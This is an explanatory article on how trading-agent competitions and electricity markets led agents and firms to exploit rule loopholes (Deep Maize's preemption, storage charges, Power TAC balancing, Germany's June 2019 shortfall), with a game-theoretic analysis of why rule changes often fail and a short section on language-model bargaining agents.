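Deep Maize preempted for the first time the next morning. Shortly after the middle of the first game, someone wrote in the tournament's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?", and asked for the administrator. At least one team had assumed that suppliers would fill its first-day requests.

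The table shows what the agents ordered at the start of the game in each heat and how much they earned. The share of capacity is based on an assumed output of 500 parts a day per line for 220 days.

| Round | Deep Maize | Games | Parts ordered on day 1, per line | Share of the line's capacity | Average profit per agent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-final 1, heat 1 | Absent | 9 | 59,390 | 54% | 2.97 |
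| Semi-final 1, heat 2 | Present, no preemption | 9 | 46,989 | 43% | −3.05 |
| Semi-final 2, heat 1 | Preempting | 8 | 27,377 | 25% | 7.02 |
| Semi-final 2, heat 2 | Absent | 9 | 70,744 | 64% | −17.51 |
| Final | Preempting | 16 | 27,172 | 25% | 4.05 |

Preemption clearly reduced early buying. On the second day of the semi-finals, agents in the heat with Deep Maize ordered well under half as much as those in the other heat, even though network problems stopped Deep Maize from preempting in one of its games. All six agents in the other heat lost money on average. Network problems also stopped Deep Maize from preempting in two games of the final.

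Preemption's effect on profits is harder to establish. In the first semi-final, the heat that ordered more parts also earned more, so early orders alone do not explain profits. Across all 51 games, Estelle and colleagues found that agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million with preemption and a loss of $4.02 million without it. They call the difference only marginally statistically significant, since there were few games and profits varied widely.

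Some of that variation comes from customer demand, which the researchers corrected for. They fitted one line relating profits to demand in the games with preemption and another for the games without. They then simulated 200,000 demand histories to estimate how often each level of demand occurs, and weighted each line's profits by those frequencies. The adjusted averages were a profit of $5.20 million with preemption and a loss of $1.41 million without. The gap shrank from $7.99 million to $6.61 million, so differences in demand appear to account for a modest part of the original gap.

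The fitted lines are also consistent with the explanation that the rush hurt agents by making them commit too early. Preemption was associated with higher profits when demand was low and lower profits in the games with the highest demand, where a large stock of half-price parts is an advantage.

The correction for demand does not account for differences in which agents played in each heat. The heat that lost $17.51 million per agent included TacTex, Botticelli and UMBCTAC, three of the agents that had been buying heavily on day 0 since early July. The heat with Deep Maize included RedAgent and PackaTAC, which kept buying throughout the game, so that heat might have done better even without preemption.

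The three games in which Deep Maize failed to preempt provide a small check on the main result, because they had the same line-ups as the games around them. Estelle and colleagues do not report profits for these games separately, but the published averages imply about $12.5 million per agent, roughly three times the average with preemption. Three games are too few to overturn the main result, and demand may have been high in all of them, but they show how much the comparison depends on the heat with the $17.51 million loss.

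The results of individual agents are more favourable to preemption. TacTex, Botticelli and WhiteBear, Cornell University's agent, moved from the ruinous heat to the final, where they faced Deep Maize. TacTex went from an average loss of $15.54 million to a profit of $5.02 million, Botticelli went from a loss of $4.83 million to a profit of $3.33 million, and WhiteBear cut its loss from $9.58 million to $3.45 million. Their other opponents had also changed, so this is not a controlled comparison either.

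Preemption probably raised average profits, but the tournament alone does not prove it, and the Michigan team was analysing the success of its own idea. The team's better evidence comes from simulations it ran afterwards. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005) uses these simulations to work out which strategies the agents would choose in equilibrium.

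### Why RedAgent won

Deep Maize came second in the final, about $2 million a game behind RedAgent. RedAgent had also beaten Deep Maize by nearly $10 million a game in their semi-final, so RedAgent's win was probably not just luck. The table shows how the six finalists bought their parts.

| Agent | Average profit ($ million) | Bought on day 0 | Bought on days 1–2 | Parts bought per game | Average price paid (% of base) |
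|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedAgent | 11.61 | 40.9% | 19.5% | 254,101 | 63.3 |
| Deep Maize | 9.47 | 31.1% | 29.4% | 226,423 | 63.2 |
| TacTex | 5.02 | 33.0% | 0.8% | 80,396 | 64.1 |
| Botticelli | 3.33 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 213,340 | 57.5 |
| PackaTAC | −1.68 | 20.4% | 3.8% | 117,545 | 73.4 |
| WhiteBear | −3.45 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 53,571 | 50.0 |

WhiteBear came last even though it paid the lowest possible price for its parts. It bought parts only on day 0, so when suppliers served other agents first, it could not make up the shortfall. Its 53,571 parts were enough for about 13,400 PCs, while RedAgent had enough for about 63,500.

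RedAgent and Deep Maize had fallback plans for the days immediately after day 0, and they were the only finalists that bought heavily on days 1 and 2. RedAgent paid 82% of the base price on those two days, far more than the 50% it had missed on day 0, but it could keep its factory supplied. TacTex, the strongest early buyer of the preliminary rounds, had no such plan. When other agents' requests blocked its own, it went back to topping up its stocks gradually and ended up with less than a third as many parts as RedAgent. Pardoe and Stone acknowledge that it could have repeated its day-0 orders on the following days.

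RedAgent's design lent itself to this kind of recovery, even though its designers had not foreseen preemption. SIGecom Exchanges' *Editor's Note* (2004) describes it as a collection of simple programs that traded with one another in internal markets. According to Zawadzki (2005), in *An Analysis of RedAgent’s Market-based Appoach to Supply Chain Management*, the programs that managed parts projected future use from recent use. Whenever they projected that the stock of a part would fall below ten days' needs, they requested more from every supplier of that part. If a first-day order failed, they would therefore project a shortage and send new requests.

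Buying parts cannot by itself explain the win, though. Botticelli bought nearly as many parts as Deep Maize, paid less for them and finished fourth. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that average prices do not show when the parts arrive or how the agent uses them. Zawadzki adds that RedAgent was the first agent to assemble a PC, made the most offers to customers and could quote the lowest prices.

RedAgent also benefited from another 2003 rule, which made storage free. It built PCs before it had orders for them and kept a large stock of finished machines. In 2004, when storage was no longer free, it lost an average of $42.63 million a game in its quarter-final and finished last. Zawadzki thinks the storage charges may be the reason, but cannot rule out others.

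## Whether ruinous play was a mistake or an equilibrium

The teams that ordered months of parts on day 0 in 2003 may have misjudged the game. If so, more skilful teams would have held back, and the losses mostly reflect inexperience. But each team may have been right to order early, given what the others were doing. In that case, more skill would not have prevented the losses, and only new rules or a disruptive rival like Deep Maize could have done so.

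The tournament results cannot settle whether ruinous play was a mistake or an equilibrium, because they show what each agent earned but not what it would have earned if it alone had behaved differently. The Michigan team therefore ran new games after the tournament and applied empirical game-theoretic analysis to them, estimating payoffs by simulation and then looking for equilibria. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work with this method, on subjects from auctions to cyber-security.

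### From simulated games to an equilibrium

Estelle and colleagues started with two versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how they bought parts on the first day, day 0. The aggressive version requests large quantities from every supplier. The baseline version treats day 0 like any other day, ordering enough to meet expected demand and keep a buffer stock.

Next they list the strategy profiles. With two strategies there are seven, one for each number of aggressive agents from zero to six. If the researchers add preemption as a third strategy, there are still seven profiles with no preemptor, six with one preemptor, and so on, for a total of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. For *N* agents and *S* strategies, the number of profiles is

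(*N* + *S* − 1)! ÷ (*N*! × (*S* − 1)!)

which comes to 462 for six agents and six strategies. At 30 one-hour games per profile, two strategies take 210 hours of simulation and three take 840. Six would take 13,860 hours, or about 19 months if the games ran one after another.

Thirty games is a small sample when customer demand varies this much. Demand averages 196 requests a day over all possible games, with a standard deviation of 77, and games tend to cluster at very high or very low demand. The team therefore applied the same demand correction to each profile that it had used on the tournament results. Because the fitted line is straight, this amounts to estimating profit at average demand. If profit rose by $100,000 for every extra daily request, and the games for one profile averaged 206 requests, the correction would take $1 million off the average profit.

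Finally, the researchers search the table of corrected payoffs for equilibria. For each profile, they calculate the most any agent could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. This gain is usually written ε. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if ε is zero and an approximate equilibrium if ε is small.

### A worked example with four buyers

The following table shows invented payoffs, in millions of dollars, for four buyers who each decide whether to rush for parts on the first day or wait.

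| Buyers that rush | Profit of each buyer that rushes | Profit of each buyer that waits | Total profit | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −9 | −27 | 2 |
| 4 | −12 | – | −48 | 3 |

If everyone waits, each buyer earns 5, but any one of them could earn 8 by rushing. Once one buyer rushes, the others earn 0, and another could earn 2 by joining it. With two rushing, a waiting buyer that joined them would get −6 instead of −4, and a rushing buyer that went back to waiting would get 0 instead of 2. No buyer can gain by switching alone, so two rushing and two waiting is an equilibrium, the only profile in the table with an ε of zero. Together the four buyers lose 4, when they could have made 20 by all waiting.

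In this equilibrium, the buyers that rush earn 6 more than the buyers that wait, but a waiting buyer would not gain 6 by switching to rushing. After its switch, three buyers would be rushing, and each would earn −6. The gap between two strategies within one profile is therefore different from the gain from switching. When three buyers rush, they do better than the one that waits, yet each of them would gain 2 by waiting instead.

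This matters for teams that learn from game records. Rushing earns more than the other strategy in every profile where both appear, so teams that copied whichever strategy had earned more would all end up rushing and lose 12 each. Teams that misread the evidence this way can therefore play more ruinously than they would in equilibrium.

The example also has a mixed equilibrium, in which every buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to rush or wait. For any one buyer, the chances that zero, one, two or three of the others rush are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Waiting earns an average of (5 + 3 × 0 − 3 × 4 − 9) ÷ 8 = −2, and rushing earns an average of (8 + 3 × 2 − 3 × 6 − 12) ÷ 8 = −2, so no buyer can gain by doing something other than tossing the coin. Game theorists call such an equilibrium symmetric because every player uses the same probabilities.

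### Four aggressive buyers out of six

The game that Estelle and colleagues estimated for 2003 is similar to the travel game. Its only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent chooses at random, has four aggressive agents and two baseline agents. Aggressive buying must therefore have been the better choice for an agent with up to three aggressive rivals and the worse choice for one with four or five. Like high bidding in the travel game, early buying stopped being the better choice once enough agents adopted it, though it took more agents to reach that point. With only about 30 games per profile, the exact split between four and two is less certain than the general pattern.

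Each aggressive agent reduced the combined profit of all six by $20.9 million on average. So if an agent made $5 million more by switching to aggressive buying, the other five together would have lost about $26 million.

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent buys aggressively with probability 0.82 and loses an average of $9.59 million. On average, about 4.9 of the six agents are aggressive, and together the six lose $57.5 million. Adding back $20.9 million for each aggressive agent suggests that the six would together earn roughly $45 million, or $7.5 million each, if they all used the baseline strategy. But that outcome would not be stable, because any one agent would gain by ordering early.

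So the rush was mostly an equilibrium rather than a mistake, at least when agents could choose only between these two strategies. Kiekintveld and colleagues also judged early buying rational despite the potential losses.

Some teams may still have been too aggressive. In the semi-final heat where agents lost an average of $17.51 million, at least five of the six had bought aggressively in the second seeding round. That is more than the four in the pure equilibrium, as one would expect if teams had copied the leaders. However, if each agent is aggressive with probability 0.82, about 70% of games will have five or six aggressive agents, so this heat does not prove that any team miscalculated.

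### Why blocking rivals raised their profits

The team repeated the simulations with one agent preempting and the other five choosing between aggressive and baseline buying. Adding aggressive agents now had no significant effect on total profit. The profit gap between aggressive and baseline agents within a profile fell from around $10 million to around $1 million.

This version has two symmetric mixed equilibria. In one, each of the five other agents buys aggressively with probability 0.03, and the expected payoff is $5.92 million. In the other, the probability is 0.99 and the payoff is $7.01 million. Such different equilibria can both exist because the choice of strategy hardly matters once the suppliers' capacity is tied up. Estelle and colleagues calculated the most that one agent could gain by changing its strategy, across every probability of aggressive buying that the others might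 share. It was $10.6 million without a preemptor and only $0.97 million with one.

An agent blocked on day 0 loses a chance to buy at half price. But its rivals lose the same chance, so they do not fill the market with surplus computers when demand is low. Each agent would have liked the others to hold back but could not make them. Deep Maize's huge requests held them all back at once, without anyone's agreement. The resulting profits are close to the roughly $7.5 million that each agent might have earned if all six had used the baseline strategy.

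In the simulations, moving from the ruinous equilibrium to either equilibrium with a preemptor raises profits by more than $15 million per agent. In the tournament, the gap between games with and without preemption was only $6.61 million after correcting for demand. The simulated figure is probably too high for the actual tournament. RedAgent and PackaTAC bought parts throughout the game anyway, so in their games there was less of a rush for preemption to stop, and network problems sometimes prevented Deep Maize from preempting.

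The rush looks less like an equilibrium when all three strategies are available. Four of the 28 profiles are pure equilibria, and each has one to three preemptors. The profile with four aggressive and two baseline agents is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one of its agents could gain by preempting. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium that the team found, each agent preempts with probability 0.58. The chance that none of the six preempts is therefore about 0.5%, and a full-scale rush would be very rare.

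By this standard, the other teams did make a mistake, because they overlooked a profitable strategy, though nearly all of them probably chose sensibly among the strategies they knew about. Researchers who leave such a strategy out of an equilibrium analysis can therefore conclude that agents chose sensibly without noticing that they overlooked a better option.

### Strategies from more than one team

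The 2003 analysis included very few strategies, all variants of Deep Maize. None had the internal markets that helped RedAgent recover when its first orders failed. Deep Maize's designers had built it for steady trading, so its aggressive version may have managed a large early stockpile worse than TacTex did, which would exaggerate the losses. The model also allowed only two levels of buying on day 0, although an agent could have bought a moderate amount. The design was kept narrow to isolate the effect of early buying, but the dollar figures therefore apply to Deep Maize and not necessarily to the agents that competed.

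Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, later tried the method on real entries from different teams. The organisers had changed the rules by then, so the results do not directly test the 2003 findings, but they show how the method performs when strategies come from several designers.

They took six agents from the 2005 tournament, which would have given 462 strategy profiles. To save time, they assigned strategies to three pairs of players instead of six individuals, which reduced the number to 56. They ran at least 28 valid games for each profile. They discarded games in which the server had received nothing from some agent on six or more days, so that network faults would not distort the payoffs.

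This time there was no pure equilibrium, because in every profile some pair could gain by switching. Following the most profitable switches always led into the same cycle of three profiles. The researchers found a mixed equilibrium by starting with equal shares of all six strategies and repeatedly increasing the shares of those that earned the most. The table compares each agent's share in that equilibrium with its tournament result.

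| Agent | Last round reached in 2005 | Average score in that round ($ million) | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantAgent | Semi-final | −6.64 | 0.400 |
| Mertacor | Final | 0.55 | 0.376 |
| TacTex | Final (winner) | 4.74 | 0.112 |
| MinneTAC | Final | −0.31 | 0.057 |
| Deep Maize | Final | −0.22 | 0.055 |
| GoBlueOval | Quarter-final | −2.60 | 0 |

PhantAgent had the largest share even though it never reached the final, while the tournament's winner had only 11%. This was partly because PhantAgent suffered least from playing against copies of itself. All six agents did badly in games with many copies of themselves, and three of the four least stable profiles consisted of a single strategy. Jordan and colleagues suggest that copies compete for the same opportunities, order parts on the same days and make the same price forecasts. ATTac's designers had expected much the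 same of eight copies of ATTac-2000 but had not tested it.

However, the pairing may have affected the ranking. Every agent in these simulations faced at least one copy of itself, which it never did in the tournament. TacTex had another disadvantage, because its tournament version could learn from one game to the next and the simulated version could not. It is hard to say how much of TacTex's low share comes from the researchers' choices.

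New entrants also upset the equilibrium, as preemption had in the 2003 game. Jordan and colleagues took an equilibrium among the top 2005 agents, which was stable only against strategies from that year, and let one pair switch to an agent from 2006. The switch raised profits by $4.2 million to $6.6 million, depending on the agent and which year's rules applied.

The method can also reveal a designer's mistake. The Michigan team substantially changed Deep Maize between the semi-finals and the final in 2006, and finished third. In the simulations, the semi-final version clearly outperformed its replacement and was part of the only pure equilibrium among that year's agents, together with TacTex and PhantAgent.

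The 2003 tournament partly makes up for the narrowness of the original analysis. Teams that had written their agents independently moved towards early buying, as the model predicts, and six such agents lost money together in one heat. Neither the tournament nor the analysis is conclusive alone, but they have different weaknesses, so together they are good evidence that individually sensible choices led to the rush. They are much weaker evidence for the exact size of the losses.

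### Language models as strategies

Wellman's group has since applied the method to language model agents. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, presented in 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents negotiate over how to divide a set of items that they valued differently. They tested nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and agents that followed simple fixed rules.

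In this game, choosing a strategy means choosing an agent. A language model works out how to bargain only after it has read a prompt describing the situation, so Smithline and colleagues call each agent a meta-strategy, a way of arriving at a strategy. They estimated the payoffs, found equilibria and assessed the agents against opponents drawn from those equilibria. They measured regret, the amount a player loses by using a given agent instead of a best response, and welfare, the total value the bargainers get. They also checked whether each side would have preferred the other's share. To see how much chance affected the results, they used bootstrapping, redrawing the recorded results at random many times and repeating the calculation on each sample.

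OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid rule called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. These weaknesses might not have appeared in a contest among language models alone, so a simple rule can be worth including even if nobody would choose it for its own sake.

In the experiment, the models made fewer blatant errors when the researchers added strategic guidance to the prompts step by step. Some of the poor bargaining therefore came from ordinary mistakes, which better instructions could reduce, rather than from equilibrium play. By contrast, better instructions to any one buyer would not have ended the rush for parts in 2003, unless they had told it to preempt.

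Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a newer study of more than 5,000 negotiation games among over 30 models, found that stronger models increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker opponents.

When principals choose which model acts for them, each new model is a new strategy that could upset an existing equilibrium. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) examines this problem. Two principals each choose one of up to 13 language models, which makes up to 169 pairings. The researchers took the payoffs for each pairing from an existing collection of simulated games. They then computed the equilibria for different sets of available models to compare the market's fairness and efficiency before and after a release.

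Rankings also depend on which opponents the researchers assume. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) scores pricing agents in two ways. The first score is an agent's average payoff against an opponent picked at random from the whole pool, as in a round-robin tournament. The second is how much a player would lose by using that agent instead of the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent. An agent that profits mainly from weak opponents can do well on the first score and badly on the second, because few weak opponents remain in equilibrium. A bad second score can mean that rivals exploit the agent or that it fails to cooperate, so researchers still have to look at what it did.

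These studies treat each model as a fixed choice, but a model may also change its tactics during a conversation. *Game of Phones* (2026) examines this in a setting other than trading, using simulated phone calls between a scammer and an agent that tries to waste the scammer's time. It estimates the payoffs of different conversational tactics from the calls, calculates how often each side should use each tactic in equilibrium, and compares these frequencies with what the language models did. If a model's frequencies are close to the equilibrium, it has found an effective mix of tactics from the conversation alone, whereas in 2003 people had to read the logs and rewrite their agents.

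## Why changing the rules often fails to remove an exploit

For 2004, the organisers of the supply chain game changed the rules to discourage the rush for cheap parts on day 0, but the agents ordered 14% more parts that day than in 2003. The agents may have misjudged the new rules, or the rush may still have been an equilibrium.

Kiekintveld and colleagues treat a repair of this kind as a two-stage game. The organiser first sets a rule, such as a charge for storing parts, and the agents then choose their strategies knowing the rule. Each possible charge creates a different game with its own equilibria, so the organiser should judge a charge by how agents will play once they have adjusted to it. If a charge allows several equilibria, the researchers judge it by the worst, since the organiser cannot choose which one the agents will reach.

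The invented game with four buyers shows how a rule change can fail. In equilibrium, two buyers rush, two wait, and together they lose $4 million. Suppose the organiser now charges a fee to every buyer that rushes.

| Fee for rushing ($ million) | Buyers that rush in equilibrium | Total profit after fees ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 20 |

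When one buyer is already rushing, a second gains 2 by rushing too. A fee of 1 for rushing still leaves the second buyer a gain of 1, so both keep rushing and each loses 1 more. A fee of 2.5 deters the second buyer but not the first, who gains 3 by rushing. Only a fee above 3 makes everyone wait, and then nobody pays it. An organiser who tried a fee of 1 might wrongly conclude that fees do not work.

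### Storage costs in 2004

For 2004, the organisers revised the suppliers' pricing formula, divided the customers into market segments and introduced a storage charge. In the qualifying round, the agents still ordered very large quantities on day 0, so the tournament's administrator raised the storage charge fivefold for the remaining rounds. The 14% increase came despite this, and it excludes games in which an agent blocked its rivals' requests.

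To find out whether the teams were making a mistake, Kiekintveld and colleagues simulated games between six copies of Deep Maize. Each copy chose one of six order sizes for day 0, from zero to 1.5 times Deep Maize's usual 11,800 parts per production line. The researchers tried annual storage charges of 0%, 50%, 100% (the tournament average), 150% and 200%.

The team ran 2,670 games over six months, sampling about a tenth of the 2,310 possible combinations of charge and strategy profile. It began with ten random profiles for each charge, then repeatedly picked the profile that looked most stable and simulated how much an agent could gain by switching strategy. The team counted a profile as stable if no switch it had tried gained the agent more than $2.5 million.

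At the tournament's average charge, estimated equilibrium orders on day 0 totalled between a third and a half of everything the suppliers could make in the game. The real agents ordered somewhat more than the upper estimate. Some teams may therefore have ordered too much, but heavy early buying was still rational.

In all the estimates, early buying also fell as storage became more expensive. This is compatible with the 14% increase, because many teams discovered early buying only during the 2003 tournament but knew about it from the start in 2004. Without the storage charge, they might have ordered even more.

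The researchers then looked for a charge that would bring day-0 orders below about a fifth of capacity, which was still more than they wanted. They fitted a straight line to their results and estimated that this would take a charge of 320% a year. When they simulated that charge, however, day-0 orders in the stable profiles were still roughly 30% to 35% of capacity, only slightly less than at 200%, and the agents lost money in almost every case. An even higher charge might eventually have stopped the rush, but only by making the whole game unprofitable.

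One likely reason is that the charge applied to storing parts, while the exploit was ordering them early. An agent could order on day 0 for delivery months later and pay nothing for storage until the parts arrived. In the 2004 final, the top three agents ordered most of their processors on day 0, but their parts arrived, on average, between day 85 and day 95. Agents that bought later also paid for storage, so the charge applied to ordinary trading as well as to the rush. The fee in the four-buyer game works better because only buyers that rush pay it.

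Like the analysis of the 2003 game, the study used only versions of Deep Maize, and its search could have missed equilibria among the profiles it did not sample. The simulated agents could change only the size of their day-0 orders. They could not block a rival, although blocking was pivotal in the 2004 final.

### FreeAgent's partial block

In 2003, Deep Maize blocked its rivals and then accepted the suppliers' smaller offers at a low price. The 2004 pricing formula made such offers very expensive. An agent that wanted to block its rivals now had to pay high prices or buy its parts later, from suppliers that gave it low priority.

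FreeAgent reduced this risk by blocking only some of the parts. Like most of its rivals, it bought processors, which make up about half the cost of a computer's parts, on day 0. It used its requests for motherboards, memory and hard disks to tie up the suppliers of those parts, then bought these cheaper parts gradually over the rest of the game.

The table shows when each finalist ordered its parts other than processors, and how many processors it had left at the end. The averages cover 14 games.

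| Agent | Average score ($ million) | Other parts ordered on day 0 | On day 1 | Later | Unsold processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | 10.28 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 3,516 |
| Mr.UMBC | 8.65 | 29% | 47% | 24% | 713 |
| UMTac-04 | 6.52 | 39% | 60% | 1% | 1,832 |
| Botticelli | 0.44 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 475 |
| Deep Maize | −5.12 | 46% | 2% | 52% | 12,153 |
| SouthamptonSCM | −10.41 | 54% | 38% | 7% | 13,651 |

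Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 recovered because they sent large new requests on day 1. Most of the suppliers' capacity was free again by then, so both agents got reasonable prices and were almost as well off as if their first orders had succeeded. SouthamptonSCM also ordered again on day 1, but it never obtained the parts in the right proportions. It finished with nearly 44,000 unsold parts in addition to its unsold processors.

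Deep Maize had no plan for a large second order. It had already bought 90% of its processors on day 0 but could not get enough other parts to go with them. It was also reluctant to pay high prices for those parts, paying 65% of the base price on average, while FreeAgent paid 88% and kept its factory running. Botticelli turned down all its first-day offers and then waited so long that its average part arrived on day 160 of 220.

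The block did not get FreeAgent cheap supplies. If processors make up half the cost, FreeAgent paid about 74% of the base price for its parts, the most of any finalist, while UMTac-04 paid about 59%. But FreeAgent sold its computers at much higher prices than UMTac-04, and Kiekintveld and colleagues consider its ability to find profitable customers its main strength. The block hurt at least two rivals, which probably helped FreeAgent too, but there are no games without the block to compare.

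The new pricing formula made Deep Maize's version of the block unprofitable. However, suppliers still reserved capacity for requests even when the sender intended to refuse the resulting offer, and FreeAgent found another way to exploit this.

### Cheap balancing energy in Power TAC

In the 2015 Power TAC tournament, electricity brokers profited from a gap between two markets. A broker had to buy as much energy as its customers would use in each hour. It could buy it in 24 successive wholesale auctions, the last an hour before delivery. If the broker still had too little, a balancing market automatically supplied the rest.

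The organisers intended the balancing market for forecasting errors, but Ansarin, Ketter and Collins found in *Analyzing and improving the energy balancing market* that brokers were using it as a regular source of supply. A broker that was short of energy paid at least 1.1 times the highest wholesale price for that hour, plus an amount that grew with the total shortfall. The organisers had added the 10% premium so that brokers would always get a better deal in the wholesale market.

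But the premium was based on the price of energy that brokers had already bought, and the next unit could cost much more. Suppose the highest wholesale price so far is €40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a broker needs one more MWh. If the cheapest remaining offer is €60, the broker saves money by staying short and paying about €44. Wholesale offers did become much more expensive as brokers bought more, and brokers could see the unsold offers after each auction.

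Forecasting errors alone should leave brokers with too much energy about as often as too little. In the 230 games of the 2015 finals, brokers were short by an average of 4.1 MWh per hour, more than 10% of their customers' average net demand. Forecasting errors were also large, partly because the organisers had just added many small solar producers to the game, and the imbalance had a standard deviation of 10.8 MWh. Brokers with large imbalances did not earn noticeably less than the others, so brokers had little reason to avoid imbalances.

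Cheap balancing energy also undermined the market's aim of encouraging demand response, which means paying customers to use less electricity at short notice, for example by switching off a water heater. Only one of the 11 brokers, CrocodileAgent, offered it. It made a 44% margin on the small amounts it sold, so the other brokers may have missed an opportunity, but they could not have earned much while the balancing price stayed low.

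To find a better price, Ansarin and colleagues calculated what the missing energy would have cost if all the brokers had bought it in the last wholesale auction, allowing for the higher prices that these extra purchases would cause. To make the wholesale market at least as cheap in 95% of cases, the shortage price had to be 2.52 times its 2015 level. In the example above, it would rise from €44 to about €111, and the broker would prefer the €60 offer. The researchers also proposed multiplying the price for surplus energy by 0.096, so that brokers wouldn't buy too much instead.

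Power TAC announced higher balancing costs for 2016 to eliminate the "perverse incentive" to run short. It is unclear whether the organisers adopted the proposed figures. *The 2016 Power Trading Agent Competition* (Ketter, Collins and de Weerdt, 2016) lists a balancing cost of 2 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour among its parameters, but not the factor of 2.52. The 2016 rules also made brokers pay for their customers' contribution to peaks in demand.

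In 2017, the organisers made the simulated city a small part of a much larger wholesale market, mainly to reduce the brokers' market power. This may also have weakened the original incentive, because a broker's last purchase raises the price less in a larger market, so the broker gains less by leaving that purchase to the balancing market. In 2018, the organisers simplified how brokers dealt with the balancing market.

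It is unclear whether these changes worked, because Power TAC's history of the rule changes gives no later figure to compare with the 2015 shortfall of 4.1 MWh. Researchers could calculate one from the simulator's detailed records of each game. But even if the shortfall had disappeared, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible, since the organisers changed several rules within three years.

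### Germany, June 2019

Companies in the German electricity market faced a similar gap in June 2019. Each company responsible for a balancing account must match the electricity it feeds into the grid to the electricity it takes out in every quarter-hour. If it is short, the grid operators cover the difference from their reserves and later charge it an imbalance price. The company can avoid this by buying electricity on the intraday market, where firms trade until shortly before delivery.

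*Beschluss BK6-19-217* (2019), a decision by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports that the grid ran so short of electricity on 6, 12 and 25 June that its stability was at risk. The shortfall on 12 June exceeded the contracted reserve of 2,898 megawatts (MW) from about 10:00 to 16:00 and peaked at around 9,700 MW. The operators used all their reserves, cut the supply to some large consumers, bought electricity on the exchange and got help from abroad.

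Germany had enough generating capacity available at all times on those days, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*. The weather explains only part of the problem. The grid operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), reports unusually uncertain wind and solar forecasts on 6 and 12 June. On 25 June there were no large forecasting errors, yet the grid was again far short of power, and the operators concluded that trading had been decisive.

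On 12 June, the imbalance price for the quarter-hour from 11:45 to 12:00 was €376.57 per MWh, while electricity for the same period sold for up to €1,300 on the intraday market. A company that stayed short instead of buying at the top price saved about €923 per MWh. The grid operators publish the exact imbalance price only later, but companies could estimate it fairly well and even buy forecasts of it. The regulator found that their shortfalls coincided with intraday prices well above the imbalance price.

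Two safeguards should have prevented this. The first kept the imbalance price from falling below the average intraday price for the hour. But companies usually balance their accounts with quarter-hour contracts, which can cost far more than hourly ones. The hourly average from 11:00 to 12:00 on 12 June was only €114.05, so the safeguard had no effect in the quarter-hour with the €1,300 trade.

The second safeguard added a surcharge of 50%, and at least €100 per MWh, when the operators used more than 80% of their contracted reserves, so it depended on how they responded to a shortage rather than on the shortage itself. On 12 June it applied in only ten of the 24 quarter-hours in which the shortfall exceeded those reserves. In the other 14, the operators had covered so much of the shortfall by other means that they used less than 80% of their reserves.

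An earlier rule change had probably weakened the incentive to balance. Until 2018, the operators chose reserve suppliers only by what they charged for standing ready, so suppliers asked little for that and very high prices for any energy they delivered. On 17 October 2017 the operators had to use offers at €77,777 per MWh, and the imbalance price reached €24,455. The regulator then required the operators to consider both prices when choosing suppliers. This made reserve energy cheaper, as intended, but also made it cheaper for a company to be short.

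In their analysis, the operators list this as one cause of the weak incentive in June. After a court overturned the 2018 rule in July 2019, reserve energy prices rose again, and the regulator accepted that the incentive to balance had probably risen with them.

Unlike the Power TAC brokers, German companies had a legal duty to balance their accounts, in addition to paying for imbalances. Deliberately staying short was therefore illegal, so it was not loophole exploitation in the sense used here. In April 2020, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that Centrica, Danske Commodities and Statkraft had failed to meet their obligations, after reaching the same conclusion about two smaller companies. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) reports fines of €200,000 for Energi Danmark and €175,000 for Optimax Energy, both for offering electricity that was not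 available.

These fines look small compared with the price gap. When the gap was widest on 12 June, a company could have saved €175,000 by being short about 190 MWh. This is only a comparison of scale, not an estimate of what either company earned.

Modest penalties might still help. *Minority games played by arbitrageurs on the energy market* (Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns, 2020) models companies that exploit the gap only if they expect to gain more than some minimum. Even a low minimum substantially reduced the swings in the total shortfall over a wide range of conditions. Deterring the largest companies worked best, while deterring only the small ones made the swings larger. On 25 June, the five largest contributors accounted for about 2,000 of the 5,500 MW shortfall, so a regulator could concentrate on a few companies.

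### What a repair has to change

In December 2019, the Bundesnetzagentur corrected the trigger for the surcharge. From February 2020, the surcharge applied whenever the net shortfall exceeded 80% of contracted reserves, even if the operators covered it by other means. But the price of €376.57 on 12 June already included the surcharge and was still less than a third of the top intraday price. The regulator admitted that the new trigger alone would not have removed the opportunity in June, and asked the operators to improve the link between the imbalance price and exchange prices.

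Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns describe the rule that followed, which requires the imbalance price to be at least 1.25 times the average intraday price for the same quarter-hour when the grid is short. The rule directly targets the price gap between the markets, but an average can lag behind the latest trades. If the average is €400, the minimum imbalance price is €500, so a company can still save €100 per MWh by staying short when the last offers cost €600. In data from 2017, before the rule existed, prices at the close of trading often exceeded 1.25 times the average. The researchers suggest including the closing price in the formula, though they think it may be too volatile to use alone.

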